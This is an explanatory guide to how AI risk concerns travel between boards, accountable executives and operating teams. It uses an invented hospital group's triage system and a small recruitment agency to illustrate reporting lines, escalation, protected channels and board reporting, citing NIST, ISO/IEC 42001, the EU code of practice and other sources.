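# How AI concerns reach leadership: communication between boards, accountable executives and operating teams

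## What boards, executives and operating teams each need to hear

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) have to pass information between the people who work with a system and the people who answer for it. These people work at three levels. The board oversees management and is answerable for the whole organisation. The accountable executive is the named senior manager who answers for the risks of one or all of the organisation's AI systems. The operating team builds, tests, runs or monitors the system, or works with it every day. An operator is any member of that team, including front-line staff who only use the system's output. The reporting line is the documented route for information about the system between these levels. Limits, authority and decisions go down it, and news of failures, risks and harms comes up. Large organisations need layers between the board and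 front-line staff because a dozen board members cannot listen to thousands of employees, but people at any layer can fail to pass news on.

Suppose a hospital group runs three emergency departments, and in each of them an AI system ranks arriving patients by urgency. Hospitals call this triage, a word risk managers also use for the first sorting of a concern by severity, urgency and owner. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe a real system of this kind that three American emergency departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. It uses what staff record on arrival, such as age, vital signs and the main complaint, to estimate the chance that the patient will need critical care, emergency surgery or a hospital bed. From those estimates it recommends a level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. The recommendation appears within seconds, with a short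 explanation, and the nurse may follow it or choose another level. The choice matters because patients at the urgent end see a doctor at once, those at the other end often go to a fast track, and those in the middle usually wait longest.

In the invented group, the operating team consists of the nurses, the analysts who monitor the system's accuracy and the engineers who install its updates. The accountable executive is the chief operating officer. Four managers stand between a nurse and the board: the shift leader, the head of department, the hospital director and the chief operating officer.

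### What each level can see

Nurses are almost the only people who see the patient and the ranking at the same time, so they are the ones who notice when a grey, sweating man is ranked 4. They also know the workarounds. For example, the night shift may find that the system ranks patients more sensibly if they enter "chest tightness" instead of "anxiety", and within a month everyone may be doing it. People who don't know about the workaround will then think the system is more accurate than it is.

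Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 18 emergency nurses at two Shanghai hospitals. The nurses expected or had found benefits, including quicker decisions and less variation between tired and rested staff. They also worried that the system would misjudge complicated cases, and they were unsure where its role ended and theirs began. One explained the lack of trust by saying that "we do not know what its judgment logic is". Eight of the 18 had never used such a system, so some of these views are expectations rather than experience. To limit the influence of rank, the researchers excluded nurses who were working as managers and used interviewers who had no authority over the participants. Hospital managers who question their own staff do not have that separation by default.

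A nurse who catches four bad rankings in a month cannot tell whether four is a lot, or whether the other two hospitals in the group have the same problem.

The executive can compare the hospitals, and also knows what the system costs and what the group would give up by dropping it. The results that Levin and colleagues report are the kind of thing that lands on an executive's desk. Comparing 180 days before the introduction with 180 days after it at each site, they found that visits rose by 9.6% and revenue by $15.4 million, while the median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292. Whether that is a bargain depends on the accounting. If most of an emergency department's costs are fixed, the operating margin rose by $12.6 million. If every visit costs the same, it rose by $0.9 million. (The costs are estimates in both versions, and the lead author works for the diagnostics company Danaher.)

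Figures like these can look excellent while something is going wrong in the department. In the same departments, the share of patients at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. The system may have recognised people who used to wait unnecessarily, or it may have sent ill people to the fast track, and length of stay doesn't show which. Patient outcomes would, and an earlier study covers them for these departments, but a finance report normally doesn't include them. Levin and colleagues also excluded 3,925 visits in which the patient walked out before staff had decided on discharge or admission. That is sensible for an economic analysis, but a nurse might think those were the visits to look at.

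The board sets the limits within which everyone else works, but sees almost none of this first-hand. It depends on what others choose to report, and many boards have not yet said what they want reported. For its *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), NACD, the American association of company directors, asked 146 respondents what their boards had done about AI. It found that 62% had set aside time for a full-board discussion, but only 23% had commissioned an audit of where the company was using AI, and 6%, or nine boards, had set metrics for management's reports. The survey covers listed companies, not hospitals, and the answers are self-reported. Still, a board that discusses AI without metrics or an inventory is discussing whatever management happened to bring. Directors seem to notice this gap, since they asked for more effective reporting on risk in general in NACD's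 *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026).

### What travels down and what travels up

The board must first tell the levels below its risk tolerance, which is the amount and kind of risk it will accept. The hospital board might accept longer waits for minor injuries but no increase in the number of patients who were given a 4 or 5 and then needed intensive care. The levels below also need authority, recorded as decision rights. For example, a nurse may overrule any ranking, and a shift leader may switch the system off for the night without asking. They also need resources, such as paid hours for someone to review the rankings that nurses overruled. NIST, the US standards agency, gives much the same list in its advice to management on AI risk.

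Boards and executives should tell operating teams the reasons for their decisions. Suppose the board approved the system because a trial at the largest hospital found no rise in missed emergencies. If a nurse at a smaller hospital with many more elderly patients knows this, the nurse can see that the result may not hold there and report that specific concern. Without knowing the reason, the nurse would have only a vague unease.

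Several kinds of news should reach leadership, and some get there much more easily than others. An incident is a failure that did harm, such as when a patient with a 5 collapses in the waiting room. Incidents often reach the top by themselves, because a family complains or a lawyer writes. A near miss is a failure that somebody caught in time, and it leaves no trace unless somebody writes it down. In *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, the Joint Commission, which is the main accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, advise hospitals to log AI near misses as they would any other patient safety event, and to keep the governing body informed of possible adverse events as well as results. Doubts and dissent are harder to log. A doubt has no event behind it yet, only a nurse's sense that the rankings have been odd since the last update.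 Dissent is disagreement with a decision already made, and raising it means disagreeing with a named superior.

For the hospital group, the needs of the three levels come out roughly as follows.

| Level | Needs to hear from above | Needs to hear from below or alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Board | What law, regulators and accreditors require | How many patients with a 4 or 5 later needed intensive care; whether senior clinicians disagree about keeping the system |
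| Accountable executive | Which goal gives way when speed and safety conflict | Workarounds; faults after updates; what proper review costs in staff time |
| Operating team | Who may overrule or stop the system; why the board approved it; what became of earlier concerns | Whether colleagues at the other hospitals see the same fault |

Neither flow is much use without the other. If only the downward flow works, the board sets its limit on missed emergencies, but nobody reports how many there are, so the directors assume the limit is being met. If only the upward flow works, nurses may send up forty remarks a week, but a shift leader who has never heard of a limit cannot tell which remark reports a breach and has no authority to act on it.

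In *The Information Bottleneck Principle in Corporate Hierarchies*, Gordon (2022) treats a company as a chain of people who each compress the information they receive before passing it on, and argues that they will compress it well only if feedback from above shows them what matters. Much of that feedback is informal, and it includes pay and performance reviews. If the chief operating officer judges hospital directors by length of stay, the directors will learn to report length of stay, even if the board's statement of risk tolerance covers missed emergencies. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* includes a check for this sort of gap between what leaders expect and what staff understand.

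### Routine reporting, urgent escalation and protected reporting

Routine reporting and urgent escalation are forms of upward communication that differ in what triggers them and who receives the message. Routine reports follow a calendar and go to the next level up. They are good at showing slow change, such as in a monthly count of overruled rankings at each hospital. Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority because the person handling it cannot or should not settle it. Urgent escalation starts with an event, and the message may have to skip levels to arrive in time.

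Protected reporting bypasses the management line when the line itself is the problem. It uses a protected channel, a route that offers confidentiality or anonymity and bans retaliation, meaning any harm done to a person at work for having raised a concern. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which sets the control standards for federal agencies, allows for this in its *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which state that information should move "down, across, up, and around reporting lines". One reason to go around them is that managers may have an interest in leaving the fault unaddressed.

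One concern can pass through all three. In March the hospital group's monthly report shows that nurses at one site overrule the system twice as often as nurses elsewhere, a routine matter that someone should look into. In April, after an update, the system gives a ranking of 5 to three patients whose blood pressure is missing from the record. The shift leader switches it off and phones the chief operating officer the same night. In May the head of department, with a budget round coming, tells the nurses to stop recording the rankings they overrule. A nurse can hardly report that instruction through the head of department, and the monthly report would not help because its figures now look better.

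### How often bad news arrives: an illustrative calculation

Suppose a nurse tells the shift leader that the system is underrating elderly patients, and suppose that each of the four managers passes such news on with probability 0.8. The number is made up, and chosen to be fairly flattering. The chance that the board hears is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

Four managers who each do the right thing four times out of five will together leave the board uninformed more often than not.

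Suppose the hospital group also has a second route, such as a patient safety office that reports straight to a board committee, and that it works only 30% of the time. The board stays ignorant only if both routes fail. If they fail independently, the chance of that is (1 − 0.41) × (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.41, so the board hears with probability 0.59. To get the same improvement from the main line alone, each of the four managers' probability of passing the concern on would have to rise from 0.8 to about 0.875. Removing two of the managers from the line would do slightly better than adding the second route, at 0.64, though few hospital groups could run that way.

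The calculation uses the same probability for all four managers and assumes that the news arrives either intact or not at all. In practice, "the system is underrating elderly patients" may reach the board as "some calibration issues remain". The calculation also leaves out delays, nurses who try again and nurses who never speak up.

News can be lost on its way up even when managers hide nothing, because short attention and honest misjudgement are enough to cause the loss. Gordon explains this with the data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory. If news can pass only from each layer to the next, layer 3 can know no more about the original events than layer 2 did, and so on up to the board. In symbols, I(L₁; L₂) ≥ I(L₁; L₃) ≥ … ≥ I(L₁; L_N), where L₁ is the layer at which the news enters and I measures how much one layer's information reduces uncertainty about another's.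 The remedy is a connection that skips a layer, such as attaching the full report to the summary or having the analyst in the room while the manager presents. Gordon offers theory and no measurements from real companies, but both of these steps take little effort.

The weakest assumption is that the two routes are independent. The gain from 0.41 to 0.59 depends on how often the safety office gets news through when the main line has failed, and the two will often fail for the same reason. Suppose half of all bad news is easy to pass on and half is embarrassing to somebody senior. Easy news gets through the main line with probability 0.72 and through the safety office with probability 0.5, while embarrassing news gets through each with probability 0.1. The averages are still 0.41 and 0.30, but the board now receives about 53% of all bad news instead of 59%, and only 19% of the embarrassing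 half, which is presumably the half it most needs. If the safety office succeeds only when the main line would have succeeded anyway, it adds nothing.

Two routes to the board can also depend on the same person. *Robust communication on networks* (Laclau, Renou and Venel, 2020) proves that a message can get through a network of intermediaries, whatever reasons they may have to distort it, only if the sender and receiver have a direct link or at least two paths connect them with no intermediary in common. If the hospital group's safety office sends its papers to the board through the chief operating officer, that officer can block both of the group's routes.

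Having separate people is not quite enough either. The proof allows for only one intermediary misbehaving at any given stage, so it doesn't cover the case where the head of the safety office and the hospital director both keep quiet because the same chief operating officer decides their pay. The method is also laborious, taking 28 rounds of communication and more than a hundred meetings in a small example from Laclau and colleagues. A direct link removes the difficulty, which is a reason for a board member to spend an occasional night shift in the emergency department and ask the nurses what they think of the rankings.

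## Writing down the reporting line

The hospital group can notice that both of its routes to the board run through the chief operating officer only if somebody has written the routes down. An ordinary organisation chart isn't enough, because it shows who manages whom but not who should be told that the AI system has been ranking chest pain too low, or who may switch the system off at night.

A documented reporting line names the people involved with each AI system and their deputies. It records what each person must report, to whom and how often, and what each may decide or stop without asking. It should fit on one page, because a nurse may need to find the right row in a hurry.

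### What goes on the page

Govern 2.1 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for documented roles and lines of communication that are "clear to individuals and teams throughout the organization". Documenting them is easier than making them clear. An executive can check whether they are clear by asking someone on the night shift whom to phone about a bad ranking. Govern 2.2 adds training for staff and partners, and Govern 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk. The Playbook that accompanies the framework lists a dozen kinds of role to define, from the board to testing and procurement, and recommends escalation paths both up through the organisation and outside it. If the hospital group bought its system, there will be faults that only the supplier can fix.

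Each person named in the reporting line needs a deputy. Suppose three people have to pass on a warning and each is away on 12% of days, or about six weeks a year. If their absences are independent, all three are at work on 0.88³ ≈ 68% of days, so the line has a gap about one day in three. If each has a deputy who is away equally often, there is a gap on about 4% of days. Gaps will be more common in August, because more people are on holiday at the same time. The deputy must also have the same authority as the person they cover, since a deputy who has to ring the absent executive for permission adds very little.

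Authority is the part of a reporting line that organisations can most easily leave vague. In its guidance for complex and higher-risk uses, the Australian Government advises organisations to define each accountable person's competencies and authority, and to provide supporting staff and resources. It also recommends that the accountable person authorise each system in writing, based on test results, and that the organisation decide who would oversee a shutdown, which is easy to overlook when buying a system.

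An organisation with several AI systems also needs a list of them. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *AI register template* (2026), from the Australian agency behind that guidance, has fields for each system's owner, status, purpose and known limitations, among others. The sample owner is a customer success manager, which suggests that the owner should be whoever runs the work that the system serves, rather than an engineer. The agency also advises appointing an administrator to maintain the register and log changes. The template has no field for a deputy or for the person to whom the owner reports, so a firm that wants its register to double as a reporting line must add both. (It should also correct the descriptions, several of which sit one row too high. The one beside "registered date" describes a risk rating.)

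### Which models are binding, and on whom

There are at least five published models to borrow from, and most of them are voluntary.

NIST is revising its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) but had not released a new version by early December 2026. According to a notice at the head of the framework, the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these subjects appears in Govern 2.1 to 2.3, so a reporting line based on those provisions will probably survive the revision.

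ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, is voluntary too, although a customer can make certification a condition of a contract. Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority and to tell people about them. It must also make somebody responsible for reporting to it on how the management system performs. Clause 9.3 requires it to review the system at planned intervals, using audit results and other evidence, and to record the outcome. Control A.3.2 requires the organisation to define and allocate AI roles according to its needs, and A.3.3 covers reporting concerns. "Top management" means the people who direct the organisation at the highest level. In a hospital group those may be the executives, so a certificate doesn't prove that anything reaches the board.

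The Australian guidance is not binding either. The Australian Government aligned it with ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, so an organisation that follows one of the three has already done much of the work needed to follow the others. General law still applies. For example, according to the guidance, directors' duty of care and diligence may be relevant when an AI system is not secure enough.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents the code as a way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. They may choose another way. The *Code of Practice Explorer*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, reproduces a passage stating that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The institute's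 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2025 as the start of the underlying duties for new models and August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the Commission.

The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed this meant about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only this chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. The chapter does not cover a hospital group that only uses such a model, but the group can still copy from it, because none of the other frameworks separates the roles as exactly.

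Measure 8.1 of the European Commission (2025) text describes a division of work that counts as compliance. A board committee, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages its most serious risks. The executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates and give narrower responsibilities to the managers below them. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and must not also run research or product development. An audit head or someone similar assures the board that the arrangements are adequate.

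Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee whether all these people get enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. In the hospital group, access to information would need the most attention, because an analyst who cannot see which patients later went to intensive care cannot count missed emergencies, however large the budget.

The UK's management responsibilities map is the only one of the five that regulators can enforce as it stands. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority require banks, insurers and the larger or more complex of other financial firms to keep one. It is a single, current document showing who holds which management responsibilities and how the reporting lines run. Each senior manager also has a personal statement of responsibilities, and the regulators can take action against a manager who failed to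 take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in the area it covers. Most smaller financial firms need the statements but not the map. The regime has no separate senior role for AI, so a bank has to place its AI systems under responsibilities that already exist. (The UK authorities consulted in July 2025 on reducing the regime's paperwork, so firms should check the current rules.)

### Who should answer for the system, and who should test it

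A single accountable executive is easier to reach at night than a committee, and has nobody else to blame when something goes wrong. A committee knows more, since in the hospital group it could include a clinician, an engineer and a lawyer. It might also care less than the chief operating officer does about length of stay. But committees meet about once a month, and each member can assume that another is following the problem up. FMSB (2026), a standards body for financial markets, held discussions with people who manage non-financial risk and similarly observed that problems may persist or recur when firms spread responsibility across teams and nobody is accountable from end to end.

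This is practitioners' judgement rather than a measured effect. But the EU code follows the same logic, giving oversight to a committee and ownership of the risks to individual executives. In the hospital group, a committee can advise before a decision and the board can question it afterwards, but one person should make the decision.

Somebody also has to watch AI risk across the whole organisation, either a new AI officer or an existing risk officer. The existing officer already has staff, access to the board and practice in comparing unlike risks, such as a ranking error and a power cut. Several authorities lean towards using existing arrangements. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance on managing technology risks, including AI, within the same portfolio as an organisation's other risks. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency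 (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, placed AI within banks' existing risk categories, according to a summary by the law firm Jones Day, *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the OCC's current term for AI. The framework is a resource for OCC examiners and sets no enforceable standards. For cyber security, the UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice one page summary* also advises boards to embed governance in their existing structures.

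The Australian Government, in its shorter guidance for beginners, advises choosing a senior leader with enough authority and enough understanding of AI to oversee all of the organisation's AI use. An existing risk officer may have the authority but not understand the systems well enough to disagree with the people who build them, which is the case for appointing a new AI officer. A new officer, however, may understand the systems but lack the authority. For one triage system, the hospital group can probably send its risk officer on a course. A company that builds AI models needs an officer who works only on AI oversight.

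Testers who report to the head of product hear about changes early and can get a fault fixed the same afternoon, but their pay and promotion depend on someone who wants the product to launch. NIST's Playbook recommends managing testing separately from development, and describes organisations in which testers report through the risk function or directly to executives. The separation is meant to guard against groupthink and people's reluctance to give up something they have already invested heavily in, both of which can affect honest people.

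When testers are separated from engineers, the engineers may tell them less, and a tester in another building may learn of an update after the nurses who use the system do. It seems best to seat the testers with the engineers but let the risk function set the testers' pay, and to send test results to the risk function and the head of product at the same time.

### The three lines model, and firms too small for it

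Many large companies, especially banks, combine these choices in the three lines model. The people who run an operation own its risks, a separate risk function advises and challenges them, and internal audit checks both and reports to the board. The main parts are standard in banking. BIS, the international organisation of central banks, defines a bank's internal control system to include reporting processes and the risk management, compliance and internal audit functions.

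Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, applied the model to companies that develop AI in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). The research and product teams would be responsible for the risks, specialists in areas such as risk and compliance would challenge them, and internal audit would check the work of both groups. Schuett argues that this could reveal risks that no team is covering, make the company's risk practices more effective, and help the board to oversee management. The last benefit is the most relevant here, because internal audit gives directors a source of information that management does not control. Schuett acknowledges that there is little good evidence that the model works, and banks already had risk functions and internal auditors before the 2008 financial crisis. Still, its logic is sound, and the EU code divides roles in much the same way.

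The usual objection to the three lines model is that it is too demanding for small firms. A firm of 30 that put two people into a risk function and two into internal audit would have 13% of its staff checking the rest. NIST concedes that three lines may be impractical for smaller organisations and offers "effective challenge" as an alternative, in which experts question important decisions and have enough authority and standing to change them.

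The European Commission's text also has a lighter version for smaller companies. One board member may oversee the risks instead of a committee, and the board may review the company's risk management periodically instead of relying on an audit head. The company still needs an executive to monitor the risks, but the lighter version omits the rule that this person must stay out of research and product development. A small firm might be wise to keep the rule anyway, because following it requires no extra staff if someone from another part of the business can monitor the risks.

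### A one-page map for the hospital group

Suppose the hospital group bought its triage system from a supplier. In the map below, the chief operating officer is still the accountable executive, but the analysts now work in the patient safety office. The board's quality committee appoints the head of that office and sets their pay.

| Person (deputy) | Reports what, to whom and how often | May decide or stop alone |
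|---|---|---|
| Triage nurse named on the roster (next nurse on the roster) | Overruled rankings and near misses, to the shift leader, during the shift | Overrule any ranking |
| Shift leader named on the roster (senior nurse on shift) | Overruled rankings, to the head of department, weekly; any switch-off, to Ruth Palmer, the same night | Switch the system off at that hospital until morning |
| Dr Bell, Dr Nowak and Dr Hughes, heads of department (each covers for another) | Faults, workarounds and staff time, to Ruth Palmer, monthly, with a copy to the hospital director | Keep the system off at that hospital for a week |
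| Steve Hollis, engineer (Ana Pires) | Planned updates, to Kavita Rao and all shift leaders, before installation; faults, to the supplier, the same day | Undo an update |
| Kavita Rao, analyst (Joel Tan) | Accuracy by hospital and age group, to Fiona Garrity and Ruth Palmer, monthly and after each update | Hold back an update that fails its test |
| Fiona Garrity, head of patient safety (Mo Saleh) | Missed emergencies and unresolved faults, to the quality committee, quarterly | Suspend the system at any hospital |
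| Ruth Palmer, chief operating officer and accountable executive (Ian Dobbs, chief nurse) | Performance, incidents and costs, to the quality committee, quarterly | Authorise the system and its updates in writing; shut it down everywhere |
| Denise Wray, head of internal audit (a partner at an outside audit firm) | Whether people follow this page, to the board's audit committee, yearly | Inspect any record, but not stop the system |
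| Peter Ames, chair of the quality committee (Lin Zhou) | The committee's decisions, to the full board, after each meeting; its reasons, to the operating team | With the committee: recommend a risk tolerance to the board; keep or drop the system |

The real page would also list phone numbers, the date it was last checked and the name of the person who keeps it up to date.

The hospital directors receive a copy of the monthly report but no longer have to pass it on. In the earlier calculation, removing one manager from the line raises the board's chance of hearing bad news from 41% to 0.8³ ≈ 51%. Adding the patient safety office, with the same 30% chance of success and the same generous assumption of independence, raises it to about 66%. The directors may dislike the change, since they answer for their hospitals' budgets, but they can still add their own comments.

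The power to stop the system grows with seniority. A shift leader can switch it off only until morning, which limits the disruption from a false alarm and gives someone with more information time to take over. Restarting after a suspension should be harder than stopping. For example, the group could require both Palmer and Garrity to agree in writing.

None of this helps if the department cannot work without the system, because a shift leader who expects chaos without it will leave it running even when it is faulty. The Australian Government advises organisations to maintain other ways of performing critical functions, and here that means nurses keep in practice at ranking patients themselves.

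Palmer's deputy is the chief nurse rather than a hospital director because the deputy may have to decide whether to suspend the system, and the group judges hospital directors on length of stay.

### A reduced version for a firm of 30

A recruitment agency with 30 staff might use a bought-in tool to shortlist job applicants. In its guidance for beginners, the Australian Government warns that a biased tool of this kind could reject hundreds of qualified people before anyone notices. It advises such firms to start with one senior leader who is accountable for all AI use, then name a person for each system. It also tells them to ask suppliers for proof of testing and to make sure people can override the system or shut it down.

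| Person (deputy) | Reports what, to whom and how often | May decide or stop alone |
|---|---|---|
| Each recruiter (the recruiter at the next desk) | Odd shortlists and complaints, to Lewis Grant, the same day | Put any applicant back on the list |
| Lewis Grant, head of recruitment and owner of the tool (Amy Stone) | Complaints, overrides and changes by the supplier, to Jane Marsh, monthly | Pause the tool and have recruiters read every application |
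| Carol Finch, finance manager (Raj Patel, office manager) | A check of 50 rejected applications, to Jane Marsh and Tom Reeve, quarterly | Pause the tool |
| Jane Marsh, managing director (Tom Reeve, outside director) | How the tool is doing, to the board, twice a year | Buy, keep or drop the tool |

Finch is not an expert in AI or recruitment, but does not work for Grant and earns no commission on placements. If 4% of the tool's rejections are clearly wrong, the probability that a random sample of 50 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87. If only 1% are wrong, the probability is about 0.39. Finch also has to recognise the mistake, which may be hard with some applications, such as an engineer's. Finch's check should therefore catch a tool that is failing badly, but could easily miss a rarer fault or a bias against a small group. To look for those, the agency could pay an outside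 tester once a year.

The agency's weak point is Marsh, who chose the tool and is also Finch's boss. Reeve gets Finch's results directly for this reason.

### Faults to look for

The easiest fault to spot is a role with no person named. The page lists the "AI safety lead" as "to be confirmed", and the nurse's report goes to a shared mailbox that nobody opens. Reports also go unread when the person named on the page left in March, but this is harder to notice. Calling every number on the page once a quarter takes an hour and finds both problems.

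A committee with no decision right does more damage, because from outside it looks like a safeguard. Suppose the hospital group has an AI steering group whose terms of reference are to "review and discuss". When missing blood pressure readings upset the rankings again, a head of department refers the matter to the steering group. Its members ask for more data. Palmer waits for their view, while they assume that the decision is Palmer's. The system stays on for five weeks, though nobody has decided that it should. The hospital group can prevent this by writing what the committee can do, such as "approve" or "suspend", beside its name. If the committee has no such power, the page should describe it as advisory and name the person it advises.

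The hardest fault to see is a tester who reports to the person being tested. Suppose Rao still worked for Palmer and found that missed emergencies were rising among patients over 80. Palmer, who has promised the board shorter stays, could delay the result without suppressing it by asking for another month of data, a reasonable request, and then for one more. A dotted line on the chart from Rao to the patient safety office would change little if Palmer still wrote Rao's appraisal.

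Suppliers who test their own products create the same problem. If the hospital group files the supplier's certificate without reading it, the supplier is in effect the only tester. The Australian Government advises organisations to request the supplier's methods and results and compare them with their own acceptance criteria. Whoever reviews the map should ask who sets each tester's pay and who can edit the tester's results before the board sees them.

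## What the board sends down and what it gets back

The hospital group's map shows who reports to whom, but not what they should tell each other. Its quality committee meets once a quarter and spends perhaps half an hour of each meeting on AI. Whatever the committee and the emergency departments tell each other therefore has to be specific enough to act on.

### A limit that staff can act on

Suppose the board adopts the statement "We have a low tolerance for AI risks that could affect patient safety." Nobody could object to it, but nobody could tell when a hospital had breached it either. A head of department who finds three missed emergencies in a quarter would not know whether three is low. A more useful version would be:

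For every 1,000 patients given a 4 or 5, the limit is 2 who need intensive care within 24 hours. The patient safety office checks the rate at each hospital every quarter. If a hospital's rate is above 2, the chief operating officer explains why at the next committee meeting. If it is above 4, the head of patient safety suspends the system there until the committee has met.

Limits like this work less well in small hospitals. Suppose 5,000 patients get a 4 or 5 each quarter at the largest hospital and 1,000 at the smallest, and the true rate of missed emergencies is 1 per 1,000 at both. By chance alone, the largest hospital will exceed the limit of 2 per 1,000 in about 1% of quarters and the smallest in about 8%. If the true rate triples, the largest will exceed it in 88% of quarters, but the smallest in only 58%. (These figures assume that missed emergencies are independent and follow a Poisson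 distribution.) Counting over a whole year at the smallest hospital would cut false alarms to 2% and catch 85% of such increases, but the committee would hear about them later.

If reaching a limit has severe consequences, people also have a reason not to notice that they have reached it. Until February 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. One of its reasons for dropping this commitment, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. This is why the hospital group's limit has a milder step at 2, and why the counting should be done by Kavita Rao, the analyst in the patient safety office, who gains nothing from a low number.

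Boards disagree about how often to revise such limits. In McKinsey's *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, Deneen DeFiore, United Airlines' head of information security, argues that companies need to revisit their AI principles constantly, even weekly or daily. That may suit a security team, but nurses can't work to a limit that changes every week. The hospital board could review its limit once a year and after any update that changes how the system ranks patients.

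Under the map, shift leaders can already switch the system off, but they will do it only if they believe the board will support them. The board can promise in writing that nobody will suffer for switching it off in good faith. It can also leave the hours when the system is off out of the length-of-stay figures the group uses to judge hospital directors. This will probably convince people more than the promise.

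The board also sends down questions. Guy Gecht, who chairs the board of Logitech, told the McKinsey panel that after another company's faulty software update caused a global outage in 2024, he asked at two companies how they could avoid the same thing. This led to a review of their crisis planning. *C-Suite Weighs in on Board Effectiveness* (Morrison, 2026) summarises a survey that asked 524 executives at listed companies how management could make boards more effective. The two most common answers were more openness about key risks and internal problems (32%) and clearer follow-up on what the board had said (31%). To help make sure questions are answered, the hospital group could end every report with a list of open ones, each with a name and a date. The list should include questions from staff to the board, since Peter Ames, who chairs the committee, owes the nurses answers too.

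### A quarterly report for the hospital group

The committee needs to hear about incidents, near misses, overdue fixes, exceptions and unresolved disagreements. An exception is permission to depart from one of the group's rules for a limited time. Exceptions need to be listed separately because they can each be reasonable but together amount to a new policy that nobody approved.

Fiona Garrity, the head of patient safety, wrote this draft for July to September. She refers to the hospitals by the names of their heads of department.

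| Subject | What happened | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies (limit: 2 per 1,000) | Bell: 6 of 5,000, or 1.2 per 1,000. Nowak: 5 of 2,500, or 2.0. Hughes: 3 of 1,000, or 3.0, which is above the limit | This could be chance: at the group's average rate, a hospital of this size would have three or more in about 23% of quarters. Rao is reading all three records, and Ruth Palmer will explain at the meeting |
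| Incidents | One. On 14 August a patient with a 5 collapsed in Nowak's waiting room and spent six days in intensive care. The record had no blood pressure reading | Nurses now rank patients themselves if the reading is missing |
| Near misses | 41, down from 63. Bell: 30 (was 29). Nowak: 2 (was 25). Hughes: 9 (was 9) | Garrity doubts that the rankings at Nowak have improved and will join two night shifts there in October |
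| Overdue fixes | The supplier promised a correction for missing blood pressure readings by 31 July. It is 61 days late | Palmer will withhold the next payment if it has not arrived by 1 November |
| Exceptions | Hughes may skip the weekly review of overruled rankings until 31 October because the reviewer is on leave. Palmer has now extended this twice | Palmer will find a replacement or end the exception |
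| Disagreements | Dr Hughes wants nurses to rank all patients over 80 without the system. Palmer wants another quarter's data first. Garrity agrees with Hughes | The committee decides at this meeting |
| Questions from June | Lin Zhou asked whether nights are worse. Eight of the 14 missed emergencies arrived at night, when the group sees a third of its patients | The numbers are too small to be sure. Rao will repeat the count in December with a full year's data |

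The total number of recorded near misses fell by about a third, but the whole fall comes from one hospital, where the head of department has told nurses to stop recording the rankings they overrule. A committee that saw only the total would be pleased. Reports should therefore show counts by hospital, and directors should ask about sudden drops as readily as sudden rises.

Palmer, as chief operating officer, may comment on the report but not edit it. People who disagree should approve the sentence describing their view, because "Dr Hughes has some reservations" would not have told the committee it had a decision to make. Palmer reports costs and waiting times separately, and the committee also gets a quarterly summary of concerns from the protected channel.

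Consultants often suggest process measures instead. Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026) recommends, among other measures, the percentage of major AI projects that have had a documented risk review. That percentage is useful in a company with fifty projects, but the hospital group has only one system, which passed its review. The group would therefore have scored 100% in a quarter with 14 missed emergencies.

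Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen (2025), in *Implementing AI Governance*, suggest that boards may need reports on AI projects every month, or in some cases every two weeks, because the technology changes so fast. The hospital committee would do better with a quarterly report, a one-page note after each system update, and separate deadlines for urgent matters, because it could not learn much from a fortnightly count of two or three missed emergencies.

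### How often boards hear about AI

Most boards don't discuss AI at every meeting. Protiviti surveyed 772 directors and executives in late 2025 and found that AI was on the agenda of every board meeting at 26% of organisations. At another 19%, the board discussed it only if management brought it up. A 2025 Deloitte survey, which EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* quotes, found that 17% had AI on the agenda at every meeting, 33% twice a year and 19% once a year. The two surveys had different respondents, so the difference between 17% and 26% doesn't show that boards became more attentive.

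Putting AI on the agenda also doesn't guarantee that a board gets information about it. In the NACD survey of American directors, the share of boards that set aside time for AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, but very few had set metrics for management's reports.

Protiviti advises nearly all boards to discuss AI at every meeting, and reports that 63% of organisations with high returns from AI do so, compared with 13% of those with low returns. But a company that gets a lot out of AI has more AI to discuss, so high returns may lead to more discussion rather than result from it. The survey also relies on respondents' own impressions of their returns.

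Directors may struggle to understand a technical report. In a Conference Board survey of 130 executives, summarised by Morrison (2026) in *AI Governance*, only 23% rated their boards as highly AI literate. The draft above therefore has no accuracy curves or technical terms.

### The legal duty in Delaware

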